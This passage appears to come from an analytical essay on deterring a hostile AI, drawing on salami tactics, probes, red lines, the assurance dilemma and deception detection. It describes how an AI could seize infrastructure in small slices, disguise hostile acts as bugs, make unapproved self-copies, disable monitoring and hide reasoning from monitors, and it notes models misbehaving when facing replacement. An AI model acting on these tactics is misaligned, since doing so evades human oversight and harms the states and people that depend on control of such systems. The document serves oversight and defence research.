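An AI can also choose how much to take at once. If seizing a whole satellite network would bring a response, the AI could take over one ground station, wait to see what happened, and then take over another. Strategists call this salami tactics, after the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed to have made his rivals cut off pieces of their own party like slices of salami. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) describes it as a series of small faits accomplis, each too limited to provoke serious retaliation. A fait accompli is a change that one side makes without the other's consent, leaving the other to accept it or try to undo it.

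Children also test limits in small steps. The website Athenarium quotes Schelling's example of a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up in it, then wades around, and before long the parents are shouting at the child not to swim out of sight.

### Ten slices

Suppose a satellite network is worth 100 to a state, and an AI takes it in ten slices worth 10 each. The state can respond by taking a slice back, but it loses 12 each time it does, which is more than that slice alone is worth. If it lets every slice go for this reason, it loses the whole network.

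The state would do much better to respond to the first slice if that stopped the other nine, since it would then pay 12 to save 100. It doesn't even need to be confident that this will work. If s is the chance that responding saves the other nine slices, it should respond when

10 + 90s > 12

which is true if s is above about 2%. The AI can raise this figure by cutting thinner slices. With a hundred slices worth 1 each, the state needs s to be above 11%.

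The minimum s that justifies a response also rises with each slice the AI takes, because less is left to save. With slices of 10, s has to be above 5% at the sixth slice and 20% at the ninth, and responding to the tenth is never worthwhile. So the state has most reason to respond at the first slice, when it has the least evidence that more will follow.

Maass's model has the same structure. A rival accepts a fait accompli when it would lose more by responding than it could expect to save in present and future influence. An aggressor therefore has a reason to seem satisfied with what it has taken. Levy (2008), in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, notes that Hitler kept each of his demands in the 1930s limited and added assurances, such as a promise to make no more territorial demands in Europe. He made that promise in September 1938, when he was demanding part of Czechoslovakia, and he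 occupied Prague six months later.

If the state loses only 12 by responding, it should respond if it sees even a 2% chance of saving the rest, so an AI would find it very hard to seem satisfied enough with the first slice to avoid a response. If the state loses 40, that chance, s, must be above one in three to justify responding, and the state might reasonably let the first slice go. Slicing therefore works best against a state that would lose a lot by any response, as it would with all of Vermeer's options for disabling a widespread AI. *When to Appease and When to Punish* (Levine and Ohanian, 2024) models a similar choice, in which a larger attack may follow a small one, and treats letting the small attack pass as a less damaging strategy to weigh against punishment.

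An AI that knows the state's reasoning exactly creates a further problem. The state will not respond to the tenth slice, because it would lose 12 to save 10 and has no later slices to protect. Responding to the ninth can't save the tenth, so the state has no reason to respond to the ninth either. The same argument applies to the eighth slice and so on back to the first. The economist Reinhard Selten described this puzzle in 1978, using the example of a chain store that faces a new competitor in each of 20 towns. He admitted that he would not follow the argument himself if he ran the store.

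The argument fails if nobody knows which slice is the last. Suppose that after each slice there is the same chance, q, that the AI will find another worth 10. A state known for giving in would expect to lose 10/(1 − q) in total, which is more than 12 if q is above one in six. Responding every time is then worthwhile because it keeps the state from becoming known for giving in. But if the AI expects the state to give in next time even if it has responded before, a single response gains the state only 10, so giving in every time is also consistent. The AI would have to work out which habit the state had.

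A response can also stop later slices without changing what the AI expects. If the state recovers the first ground station by cutting the connection through which the AI would have reached the others, s is high however well the AI understands the state. Against an AI that predicts the state accurately, this kind of response is worth more than one meant to change the AI's expectations.

### Getting round a commitment

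*Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (George and Smoke, 1974) examined eleven Cold War cases in which American deterrence had failed in some way. In nearly all of them, it failed gradually. The Soviet Union and China seldom did exactly what the United States had warned them not to do. They "designed around" the threat by finding another way to get what they wanted.

According to Levy, a challenger may try a fait accompli if it thinks a defender's commitment is weak, or a limited probe if it finds the commitment ambiguous. A limited probe is a small, reversible step that forces the defender to show what it will do. Levy's examples include the Berlin Wall. On 13 August 1961, East German forces closed the border with barbed wire, which they could have removed in a day. The Western powers did not intervene, and workers began replacing the wire with concrete later that week.

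Even if the commitment is firm, a challenger can apply controlled pressure by exploiting a weakness in the defender's position. In 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin without attacking the Western garrisons. The Western powers would have had to start the fighting to reopen the roads, so they supplied the city by air.

States that want territory often just take it. In *By fait accompli, not coercion*, the political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which a state seized territory by fait accompli, and only 13 in which a public threat made another state hand territory over. These figures suggest that a defender should expect to find out about a challenge after it has happened. They leave out private threats, and they do not show that a fait accompli is more likely to succeed, because that would require knowing how often states tried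 each method.

Altman has since collected data on 175 attempts at conquest up to 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), an announcement of his book on the subject, states before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area, whereas they now more often seize a small area and try to avoid war. Miscalculated seizures have started many of the wars since 1945.

In April 1982, for example, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic. Its troops had orders to avoid killing the British marines there, and its leaders did not expect Britain to fight over 1,800 people 8,000 miles away. Britain sent a fleet, and about 900 people died before it recaptured the islands in June. An AI that took care not to hurt anyone could misjudge a government in the same way.

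A fait accompli can be a single act rather than one of a series. *War on the Rocks* gives the example of Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, who nationalised the Suez Canal in one step in 1956. An AI that knew how much a state would tolerate could take that much at once.

### How a probe works

In November 1958, the Soviet Union probed the American position in Berlin in steps. On the 10th, Khrushchev said it was time for East Germany to take control of access to the city. Washington made no public reply. Four days later, Soviet personnel stopped three American army trucks on the motorway just outside Berlin and held them for eight and a half hours.

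The NATO commander, General Lauris Norstad, proposed sending a test convoy and rescuing it with as little force as possible if the Soviets stopped that too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to do it at once. President Eisenhower preferred to consult the allies first and suspended all convoys in the meantime. On the 27th, the Soviet Union gave the Western powers six months to agree to a new status for West Berlin.

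George and Smoke conclude that the Soviets were probably testing Western reactions, though they had no Soviet documents to confirm it. They add that such a probe would have appealed to Moscow because Soviet doctrine accepted even a risk that was not small if the leadership could reduce it at any moment. The Soviets could easily do so here by releasing the three trucks. But American hesitation over the trucks would have been a poor guide to what the United States would do about the city. The United States did not withdraw, and the Soviets let their deadline pass.

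Suppose the AI is sure that the state will respond to one of the ten slices but has no idea which. Each slice is worth 10 to the AI, and a response takes back the latest slice and leaves the AI another 25 worse off. The first slice has a 10% chance of triggering the response. If the state doesn't respond, the chance rises to one in nine for the second slice and keeps rising after that. The AI should continue while the risk is below 10/35, or about 29%. It should therefore stop after seven slices, because the eighth carries a one in three risk, but there is a 70% chance that the state responds by then.

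Now suppose the AI begins by thinking it equally likely that the state will never respond. Each slice that draws no response then raises the AI's estimate of that probability.

| Slices taken so far | Risk of the next slice if a response is certain to come | Risk if there was an even chance of no response at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 6% |
| 6 | 25% | 7% |
| 7 | 33% | 8% |
| 9 | 100% | 9% |

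In the last column, the risk stays well below 29%, so the AI keeps going until the state responds or the AI has everything. A state that intends to respond at some point therefore has good reason to convince the AI that it will.

An AI that could predict where the state would respond would not need to probe. If the state is certain to respond at some point, the AI would take every slice before that point and then stop. It would gain 45 on average, compared with 24.5 for the AI that has to probe. The state would lose 45 to the AI that predicts and about 50 to the one that probes, including what it loses by responding. In this example, better prediction helps the AI a lot and also helps the state slightly, by avoiding clashes.

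But the state would lose the warning that testing gives it. Levy notes that when deterrence fails in stages, the defender has time to strengthen its threat. In 1958 the stopped trucks alerted Washington almost two weeks before the Soviet ultimatum arrived. An AI that could predict the red line might do nothing visible until it was ready to take everything short of it.

In practice an AI would probably combine prediction with probing, because it has few past crises to learn from and probes would give it fresh evidence about the government it was facing. Probes could also mislead it, as GPT-5.2's conduct on quiet turns misled its opponents in Payne's simulation. And a probe can change the point at which a government retaliates, because a government that has tolerated six incidents may be less patient about the seventh than it expected to be.

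### Sharp and vague lines

An opponent can learn from a sharp red line what it can get away with as well as what it can't. Levy notes that specific threats reduce misunderstanding but leave loopholes. The Western threat over Berlin covered military action, so the Soviet Union used blockades, deadlines and a wall. Schelling jokes in *The Art of Commitment* that if the United States let the Soviets have California and then fought them over Texas, the Soviets could sue for breach of promise.

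A vague line has no obvious loopholes, and it can keep a cautious opponent far from it. In the example with ten slices, suppose the AI would lose 100 instead of 25 if the state responded. It should then refuse any slice with more than a 9% risk of a response. If it didn't know where the response would come, it would not take even the first slice, which carries a 10% risk. But an AI that could predict the line would still take 45 on average, so the state would gain nothing from keeping the line vague.

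Vagueness still helps if the state itself has not decided what it would do, but only to the extent that the AI cannot predict the decision. Officials who say they are keeping their options open may be easier to predict than they think.

George and Smoke found that challengers nearly always concluded beforehand that they could calculate and control the risks. Levy adds that people are usually more reluctant to bet on unknown odds than on known ones. An AI that predicts accurately would have better grounds for this confidence than any human government has had, so it might challenge states more often.

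A sharp red line has one advantage even against an AI that predicts accurately, because leaders who publicly name a specific act face a political penalty if they ignore it. How far this binds them depends on the wording of the threat. In August 2012, Obama said his red line for Syria was "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons being moved or used. The following June, the White House said the Syrian government had used them several times on a small scale, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people. It promised the rebels more help but did not attack. The much larger chemical attack near Damascus came two months later.

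Forbidding any use of chemical weapons would have left less room for small attacks. But if Obama was not willing to bomb Syria over a few deaths, the stricter line would have been a bluff, and an AI that predicted his resolve accurately would have treated it as one. Altman warns in slides published by the consultancy NSI (2018) that a clear declared policy does not always prevent faits accomplis. A state gains little against such an AI by announcing a line anywhere other than the point at which it would actually respond.

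### Drawing a line across AI progress

Researchers have argued about a similar problem in a proposal for states to deter one another from building dangerous AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested that states would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed about to produce a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, an arrangement they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). These threats target governments, and the AI is the subject of their dispute.

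In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. Most of them resemble Schelling's, but two concern the red line itself. It must be impossible to do the unwanted thing without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line.

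MIRI thinks MAIM's biggest weakness is its red line. Hendrycks had suggested drawing it at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AIs design their successors without people. MIRI replies that this comes very late, and that a project could approach it by salami slicing, since each new model speeds up researchers a little more than the last. A model built for ordinary programming may also turn out to be good at AI research, and developers can improve a model considerably after its main training. Even developers find it hard to predict what their next model can do, and a foreign government would have to judge this through spies.

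Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a threat can deter without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold by shutting down the US power grid. Many laws likewise rely on vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold like "AGI" would be too vague, but they expect states to clarify their lines by talking to each other. If talking fails, an early, mild act of sabotage would show a rival that it had crossed a line.

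The power grid example supports both sides. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport companies, apparently to prepare to disrupt them in a future crisis. The vague threat may have prevented a blackout, but it did not prevent these intrusions.

Early sabotage might not work as a warning either. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises on AI competition, teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret while continuing their own. The sabotage slowed them down but became a normal part of the contest. Delaney is more optimistic in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, observing that it is unclear what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen. Delaney estimates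 about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it will slow AI development by at least six months.

MIRI would prefer earlier red lines that are easier to monitor, such as limits on making advanced chips or on gathering them in data centres. These limits can be precise because inspectors can count chips, which makes small violations easier to notice. But exceeding a limit by 1% is hardly worth bombing a data centre and risking a war over, and a country that gets away with 1% can then try 2%.

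Hendrycks and Khoja's argument also assumes that governments are unsure about one another. That is fair for the United States and China, but it would not hold for an AI that could tell how each would react. To deter such an AI, a state would do better with red lines that the AI cannot cross gradually. For example, a rule against copying itself onto a machine its operators did not approve would work better than a rule against "gaining too much influence", which has no natural threshold.

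### Attacks that look like faults

States often disguise their probes. Maass quotes Schelling's advice to pretend that a trespass was "inadvertent or unauthorized" if it meets resistance. In 1818 the American general Andrew Jackson seized Spanish forts in Florida while fighting the Seminoles. President Monroe said that Jackson had gone beyond his orders, and gave the forts back. But the episode had shown how weakly Spain held Florida, and Spain agreed to hand it over the following year. The annexation is one of Maass's two main case studies of salami tactics.

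An AI would have an even better excuse, because software often malfunctions. An agent that copies files to the wrong server or switches off a monitoring program might be testing the state's reaction or might have a bug, and its developers may be unable to tell which. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for some of its agents' misconduct.

Suppose a state records 1,000 such incidents a year, of which 990 are faults and 10 are hostile. The state loses 12 whenever it responds, but prevents a loss of 100 if the incident is hostile. Responding is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that an incident is hostile is above 12%. If the state can't tell the two kinds apart, that chance is 1% for each incident, so it would ignore them all, including the 10 hostile ones.

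A state could better distinguish hostile incidents from faults by looking at what kind of incident occurred. Suppose 1% of incidents are hostile, and half of those affect security monitoring, but only one fault in 20 does. An incident that affects monitoring then has a 9% chance of being hostile, which is still too low to act on. If the same system causes a second one, the chance rises to 50%, provided that faults occur independently. They often don't, since one bug can cause the same failure repeatedly. A careful AI could also imitate common faults, although it would then be limited to what common faults can do.

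The state can avoid much of this problem with a response that makes sense whatever the cause. Disconnecting a system and restoring an earlier version is a normal way to deal with a bug, and it might also stop a hostile AI. If the state loses less than 1 each time it does this, and doing it would prevent the loss of 100, it is worth doing after every incident, even when the chance that a hostile AI was responsible is only 1%, so an AI could not escape it by looking faulty.

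### Small responses and running totals

Responses that require little sacrifice generally help against slicing. If the state can take back a slice worth 10 by giving up 6, it should do so every time, even without considering the future, and an AI that predicts the state well will expect it to. The AI could switch to slices worth 5, but it would need twice as many to gain the same amount, and the state could look for a response that requires even less sacrifice.

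This has a limit, because even a small response takes investigation and staff time. A mild response may also fail to take back what the AI gained. An AI that has copied secret data keeps it after the state disconnects the server, so the state would have to make the AI lose something worth more than the data.

A state could also respond somewhere else. The think tank CEPA, writing about China's growing pressure on Taiwan's airspace, argues that a state need not respond to slicing by fighting over a particular incident. Responding elsewhere lets the state choose an action that does little harm to itself and a lot to its opponent. But Maass warns that retaliating elsewhere can escalate the conflict without recovering what the state has lost.

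Another remedy is to make small steps impossible. In George and Smoke's account, the Western garrisons in Berlin were meant to be just large enough that the Soviets could not take the city quickly without an unmistakable, large-scale attack. Slantchev's *credible commitments* compares American troops in Europe to a pane of plate glass, which nobody can get through without breaking it. Troops used this way serve to make an attack unmistakable rather than to make leaders angry about dead soldiers, and that purpose suits computers better. A state could require two officials, each with a separate physical key, to approve any change to a satellite's controls. A bug might crash the control program, but it would be very unlikely to forge two approvals, so an AI that forged them could not pass off the forgery as a fault.

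A state can also add up what the AI has taken and respond to the total. Suppose the state would lose 12 by responding but would recover everything the AI has taken so far. Responding is then worthwhile after two slices of 10, but not after one. An AI that foresees this will stop after one slice, or at a total of about 12 if it takes thinner slices. The state then loses at most about 12 instead of 100.

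This works only if the state can still recover the earlier slices when it responds. Maass notes that aggressors have a strong incentive to make each gain hard to reverse before the other side decides what to do. If the AI could secure each ground station within a week, the state could never recover more than the last week's slices. If it punished the AI for the earlier ones, it would again be retaliating with nothing to gain.

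Somebody also has to add up the slices. A bank, a power company and a satellite operator might each lose one and see no reason to tell the others, and an AI could spread its slices among them on purpose. But an office that collected all their reports would collect ordinary faults too. If there were 990 faults a year and 10 hostile acts, the faults alone would soon push the total past the threshold, and the state would end up punishing even an AI that had done nothing wrong. The state would do better to count only events that faults rarely cause, such as forged approvals and unapproved copies.

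## Why a believed threat can still fail

A state might punish an AI that has held back, either because of a false alarm or on purpose. Deliberate punishment would break the assurance that every threat needs. In a profile by Harvard's Belfer Center, the political scientist Reid Pauly uses Schelling's example of someone who shouts "Stop or I'll shoot" to illustrate the problem. The warning works only if it also implies that the speaker won't shoot a person who stops.

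The condition for deterrence is the same as with false alarms, (p − f) × L > G, except that f now includes deliberate punishment of an AI that has held back. Suppose the AI with 20 to gain and 100 to lose knows it has a 60% chance of being shut down if it crosses the line and a 45% chance if it doesn't. Its average loss is 45 if it holds back but only 40 if it crosses, because the gain of 20 offsets part of the expected loss of 60. It therefore crosses, even though it fully believes the threat.

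A human opponent might comply with a threat in the hope that the state would then keep its promise to leave them alone. An AI that read leaders accurately would know whether they intended to keep that promise, so a state could not bluff about sparing the AI any more than about punishing it. A state that did intend to spare the AI would benefit, because the AI would believe it without further proof.

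It is hard to see how a responsible government could sincerely promise not to shut down an AI that complies with its threat. If a government has to threaten an AI to stop it from seizing a satellite network, it knows that the AI would seize the network if it safely could, which is a strong reason to shut the AI down. The government may also want to do so soon. Goldstein expects AIs to gain power quickly, partly because they will help to improve their successors, and notes that states sometimes attack a rival before it becomes too strong. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for this reason. A state that could disable an AI this year but perhaps not next year would have a similar motive, even if the AI had behaved well.

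Developers also retire models without hostile intent, including all three in Payne's simulation. If an AI put the chance of its own retirement at 90%, a threat to shut it down could raise that chance by at most 10 percentage points. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly because some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. A promise like this could make compliance safer for the AI. But it would help deterrence only if it excluded models that had crossed a red line, since otherwise it would also soften the threatened punishment.

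### The assurance dilemma

Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues that when a state makes its threats more credible, it tends to make its promise not to punish compliance less credible. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. Suppose a government can stop an AI only by sending engineers to each data centre. It is 30% likely to do this if the AI crosses the line and 5% likely if the AI complies. That 25-point difference is enough to make the AI comply. The government then installs a switch that stops every data centre at once. It is now 60% likely to shut down the AI for crossing the line, but because the switch is so easy to use, it is also 45% likely to shut down a compliant AI. The AI now crosses the line because the difference has fallen to 15 points, which is too small to deter it.

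According to Pauly, different counts put the success rate of American threats at 18%, 29% and 31%. Other research puts the rate for stronger states in general at 36%. Pauly thinks neglect of assurance helps explain these low figures, and counts about thirteen threats for every assurance in US national security strategies published since 1987. The success rates alone don't establish this. They mostly concern demands that a target change its behaviour, and Fearon's point about selection applies to them too, since a country that openly defies the United States is probably unusually determined. Pauly's main evidence comes from the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, and includes recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings.

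Libya also shows how an assurance can lapse. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and relations with the United States and Britain improved. In 2011 both countries joined a NATO air campaign that helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, whom they killed. North Korea's foreign ministry said the earlier deal had been a way to disarm Libya before invading it. The 2011 campaign had other causes, chiefly Gaddafi's attacks on the rebels, and hardly anyone in 2003 could have foreseen it. A predictor that correctly judged Western leaders sincere in 2003 would still have been wrong about their successors.

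A concession is more dangerous when it weakens the side that makes it. In Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus's 2017 model of such crises, the target may need an assurance that the other side won't use its new advantage to demand more. Goldstein's example is an off-switch. An AI that accepted one would depend on the state's restraint from then on, so a compromise would be hard to find. Deterrence is easier in this respect because the AI only has to refrain from something. Even so, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, treat assurance as a problem for both deterrence and compellence.

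Pauly gives several reasons why states punish targets that have complied. One is that a state often has more than one demand, so a government that told an AI to stop copying itself might shut it down for refusing inspections even after it stopped. Pauly proposes attaching a separate punishment to each demand, so that a target that meets only some of them avoids part of the harm.

Several states may also each be able to act alone. Three nuclear powers that each have a 10% chance of responding to defiance can together deter the AI, because the chance that at least one responds is 27%. But if each also has a 5% chance of attacking an AI that complies, the chance that at least one does so is 14%. Complying then lowers the AI's risk of attack by only 13 points, which isn't enough to deter it. The state making the threat therefore has to show that it can restrain the others, which would be difficult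 if the AI ran on machines in several countries.

Complying can also reveal past misconduct. An AI that handed over a secret copy of itself would be admitting that it makes secret copies. Pauly suggests that the state first tell the target what the state already knows, so that the target reveals nothing new by confessing. An AI that could see the government's files would already know what was in them, and would confess only to that.

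A state's assurance that it won't punish compliance doesn't have to be perfect. If the state is certain to respond when the AI crosses the line, the AI will hold back even if it thinks there is a 75% chance it will be punished even if it complies. A state that is only 30% likely to respond has to keep the chance of punishment despite compliance below 10%.

### Refusing to give in

An AI might also defy a threat on principle. If others threaten it only because it gives in, it may face fewer threats by never giving in, like the AI in Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail example. Whether the AI benefits from this policy depends on how often the other side recognises it.

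Suppose a government binds itself to respond only when it expects the AI to yield. An AI that yields gains nothing and loses nothing. An AI that refuses gains 20 if the government recognises its policy and makes no threat. If the government fails to recognise the policy, the AI crosses the line, suffers the response and ends up 80 worse off. With v as the chance of recognition, refusing is better if

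20v − 80(1 − v) > 0

which requires v to be above 80%. If the response would make the AI lose 1,000, v has to be above 98%. An AI whose policy humans cannot see should therefore usually yield.

The United States and Britain follow such a policy by refusing to pay ransoms to terrorists, partly to discourage kidnapping. In 2014 Islamic State murdered several American and British hostages after freeing French and Spanish ones, whose governments had reportedly paid. The policy had not protected the Americans and Britons from capture. It may still have prevented other kidnappings, but those would be hard to count.

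Refusing to yield makes sense only against threats that depend on the target's willingness to yield. If a company would restore an earlier version of a compromised server regardless, an AI can't prevent this by being stubborn. It has to decide whether the intrusion is still worthwhile given that the server will be restored. Responses that serve states' own interests therefore protect them better against a stubborn AI than retaliation that would only harm both sides.

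The state and the AI may disagree about who is threatening whom, just as Kokotajlo's two AIs disagreed about what counted as bullying. An AI that thought it had an equal claim to the satellites might see the state's warning as extortion and ignore it.

A policy of refusing is itself a commitment, so it adds to the race to commit first. In June 2026, the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni described such a race between two AIs in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. In the model, each AI eventually chooses a program to negotiate for it. Before then, it can commit to part of a program, find out what the other has committed to, or spend time preparing. The programs can be conditional. For example, one might demand everything if it can prove that the other would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half.

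DiGiovanni points out that an AI may prefer not to know what the other side has done. Suppose Alice wants to commit to a sophisticated policy but can't yet do so credibly. Bob could exploit the delay by committing to a high demand, but he gains only if Alice learns of it and gives way. She may therefore cut off her sources of information until she can commit credibly. Bob can do the same, and they may then commit to incompatible demands, with Alice insisting on 50% and Bob on 70%.

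The more an AI watches a government, the more easily that government can influence it with a commitment, which is a problem for an AI whose great strength is reading governments. The AI could stop watching, but it would lose its forecasts and might struggle to convince anyone that it had stopped. A government would also find it hard to avoid learning of the AI's commitments, because the AI could publish them in newspapers.

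Conditional programs could reduce the danger by checking whether two demands are compatible and renegotiating if they are not. But DiGiovanni assumes that each side can make fully credible commitments and has no private information, and neither assumption fits a government facing an AI it does not understand. DiGiovanni also does not assume that the two sides have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments, so even very capable negotiators could fight.

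### Making carried-out threats less harmful

A surrogate goal could reduce the damage done when a threat fails and the threatener carries it out. It is an extra goal that someone gives an AI agent to divert threats from what that person really cares about. Suppose Bob lets an AI run his business, and a competitor threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking him unless he leaves the local market. Bob could train his agent to treat the competitor burning $100 as equally bad. The competitor could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refused and the competitor burned the money, Bob would lose nothing.

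Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could adopt this goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In the first version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the second, it threatens to burn the money that spreading them would have cost. A third version of each scenario contained a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on pineapple pizzas. The models were supposed to react to the threat to burn money exactly as they had originally reacted to the ordinary threat, and to ignore the pointless one.

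The simplest method was to explain the surrogate goal in the prompt. Another was to train the model further on suitable responses. In a third, the model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money. If it did, the model rewrote it as an ordinary threat, then answered the rewritten version in a new conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals. The fourth method was the same except that a specially trained model did the rewriting.

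Further training came closest to the intended behaviour, with the three-step method just behind and the simple prompt much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues also tested 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, because they did not want the agents to start campaigning against people such as artists who burn banknotes. In these scenarios, the three-step method changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5%, compared with about 9% for further training.

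The models tested were old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Even the strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones until Oesterheld and colleagues told them not to. No scenario included a live opponent, so the experiments do not show whether threateners would switch to burning money. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a threatener would first have to believe that the agent cared about it.

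Surrogate goals are more obviously useful to a state that uses AI agents and fears threats against its people than to one trying to deter a hostile AI. A developer could train an AI to dislike some harmless event as much as losing its data centres. A state could then threaten to cause that event, and the threat would be credible because the state would lose almost nothing by carrying it out. But anyone else could blackmail the AI just as easily, which is one reason to choose a surrogate goal that makes a threatener lose as much by carrying out the substitute threat as the original. An AI that had escaped with goals its makers did not intend might not have kept the surrogate goal either.

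### What states cannot see in the AI

A state may be worse at judging the AI than the AI is at judging the state. Goldstein gives several reasons why people would find an AI's strength unusually hard to judge. Test scores are a poor guide to performance in war, and there has been no earlier conflict to learn from. A conflict might mostly be about control of information and networks, where there is little military experience. Biological and chemical weapons might not affect an AI. The AI might also make decisions far faster than people and behave in ways that never appeared in testing.

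A state that misjudges how much an AI stands to lose could threaten too little or too much. Suppose a state believes that an AI runs in a single cluster of data centres and would lose 100 if the power went off. A 50% chance of a response then seems more than enough to deter the AI from crossing a red line to gain 20. But if the AI has copies in three other clusters and would lose only 25, its expected loss is 12.5, which is less than the gain, so it crosses the line.

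Suppose the state thinks the AI would gain 55 from the satellites when the true figure is 20, so it installs the switch that stops every data centre at once. The threat to send engineers would have deterred the AI, but with the switch installed, the AI no longer has a reason to comply.

Intentions may be even harder to judge. Human enemies sometimes keep a war limited by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein argues that people and AIs may lack such boundaries, since an AI might have no cities, territory or civilians of its own. In one of his games, each side chooses limited or total war. Each gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Limited war is therefore the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely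 to choose it too. An AI that could read the state would know whether the state was that likely to limit itself, but the state would have to guess about the AI.

Researchers are trying to understand AIs by examining the activity inside them. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team used to concentrate on fully explaining how models work, which has proved difficult. The team now gives priority to research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

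Lindsey reports that the need is growing because models write down less of their reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its working, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tools that translate internal activity into ordinary language have been more successful, and Anthropic already uses them to monitor its models, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

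*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tools. One copy of a model turns a piece of internal activity into text, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the text alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the text must contain, but the training does not directly reward text that is true or easy to understand. Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

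This matters for a state that wants to predict how an AI would react to a threat. If the developer had kept a copy of the AI, officials could threaten the copy and see what it did. But a copy that recognised the test might pretend to be deterred. A tool that reads the copy's internal activity could expose this if it worked, though the result might not apply to the escaped AI if that AI had changed since the developer saved the copy.

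### Deterring an opponent one cannot understand

A state may be able to protect itself without working out what the AI is thinking. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies simulated players who differ in how deeply they reason about one another. A shallow player assumes that its opponent follows simple rules. A deeper player can simulate the shallow one, including its beliefs after each move, and use that simulation to deceive it. The shallow player cannot represent such an opponent, so it never suspects deception.

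In the paper's main game, a sender receives one unit of money in each of 12 rounds and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing for that round. A shallow receiver tries to work out whether the sender is making random offers or is a simple bargainer who will offer more after a refusal. If the offers are random, refusing won't raise later ones, so the receiver accepts any share.

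The deeper sender exploits this by pretending to make offers at random. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a simple bargainer would hardly ever make, and then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver stays convinced that they are random and keeps accepting them. Depending on how much it wants to keep, the sender gets 40 to 70% more than the receiver expected.

Alon and colleagues gave the receiver two checks. The first compares the pattern of offers with what each familiar type of sender would produce, partly by compressing the sequence of offers like a computer file, since an overly repetitive sequence compresses too well. The second compares the receiver's total earnings with what it should have earned. If no familiar type passes both checks, the receiver concludes that it faces something it doesn't understand and refuses every offer for the rest of the game.

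Refusing everything also deprives the receiver of money, but the threat works because the sender can foresee exactly when the receiver will do this. To avoid being refused, the sender has to vary its offers and let the receiver earn roughly what a random sender would have given it. At one setting, this reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The sender still deceived the receiver but gained less from it.

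Another test used a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. One player knows which of two payoff tables applies, and its opponent has to infer this from its moves. When the informed player tried to bluff, an opponent that reasoned more deeply recognized the bluff and won 2 points from it each round. With the pattern check, the informed player detected a problem and switched to the move whose worst possible outcome was least bad. The deeper opponent could then score no more than zero.

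The main drawback is false alarms, because a suspicious receiver eventually refuses offers even from senders that really are random. Suppose the receiver accepts only total earnings between the 30th and 70th percentiles of what a random sender would give it. A random sender fails this check 60% of the time, and repeating the check after every round makes failure more likely. In the simulations, strict settings left the receiver with almost nothing from random senders. Some settings also cut its earnings from one of the deceptive senders by more than half, and the greediest sender often preferred not to deal with the receiver. No single setting worked best against every sender.

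A state could use a similar rule against an AI, such as disconnecting all of a company's AI systems if losses exceeded what ordinary faults could explain. The state would not have to discover how the AI had caused the losses. But Alon and colleagues' receiver is programmed to carry out its threat, whereas officials might relent because hospitals and banks might need the systems.

The rule also needs time to work. The receiver could detect the deception because the sender took a little in each of 12 rounds. An AI that behaved normally until it could take everything at once would show no unusual pattern beforehand. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that their method would have to guard against a betrayal in the last round.
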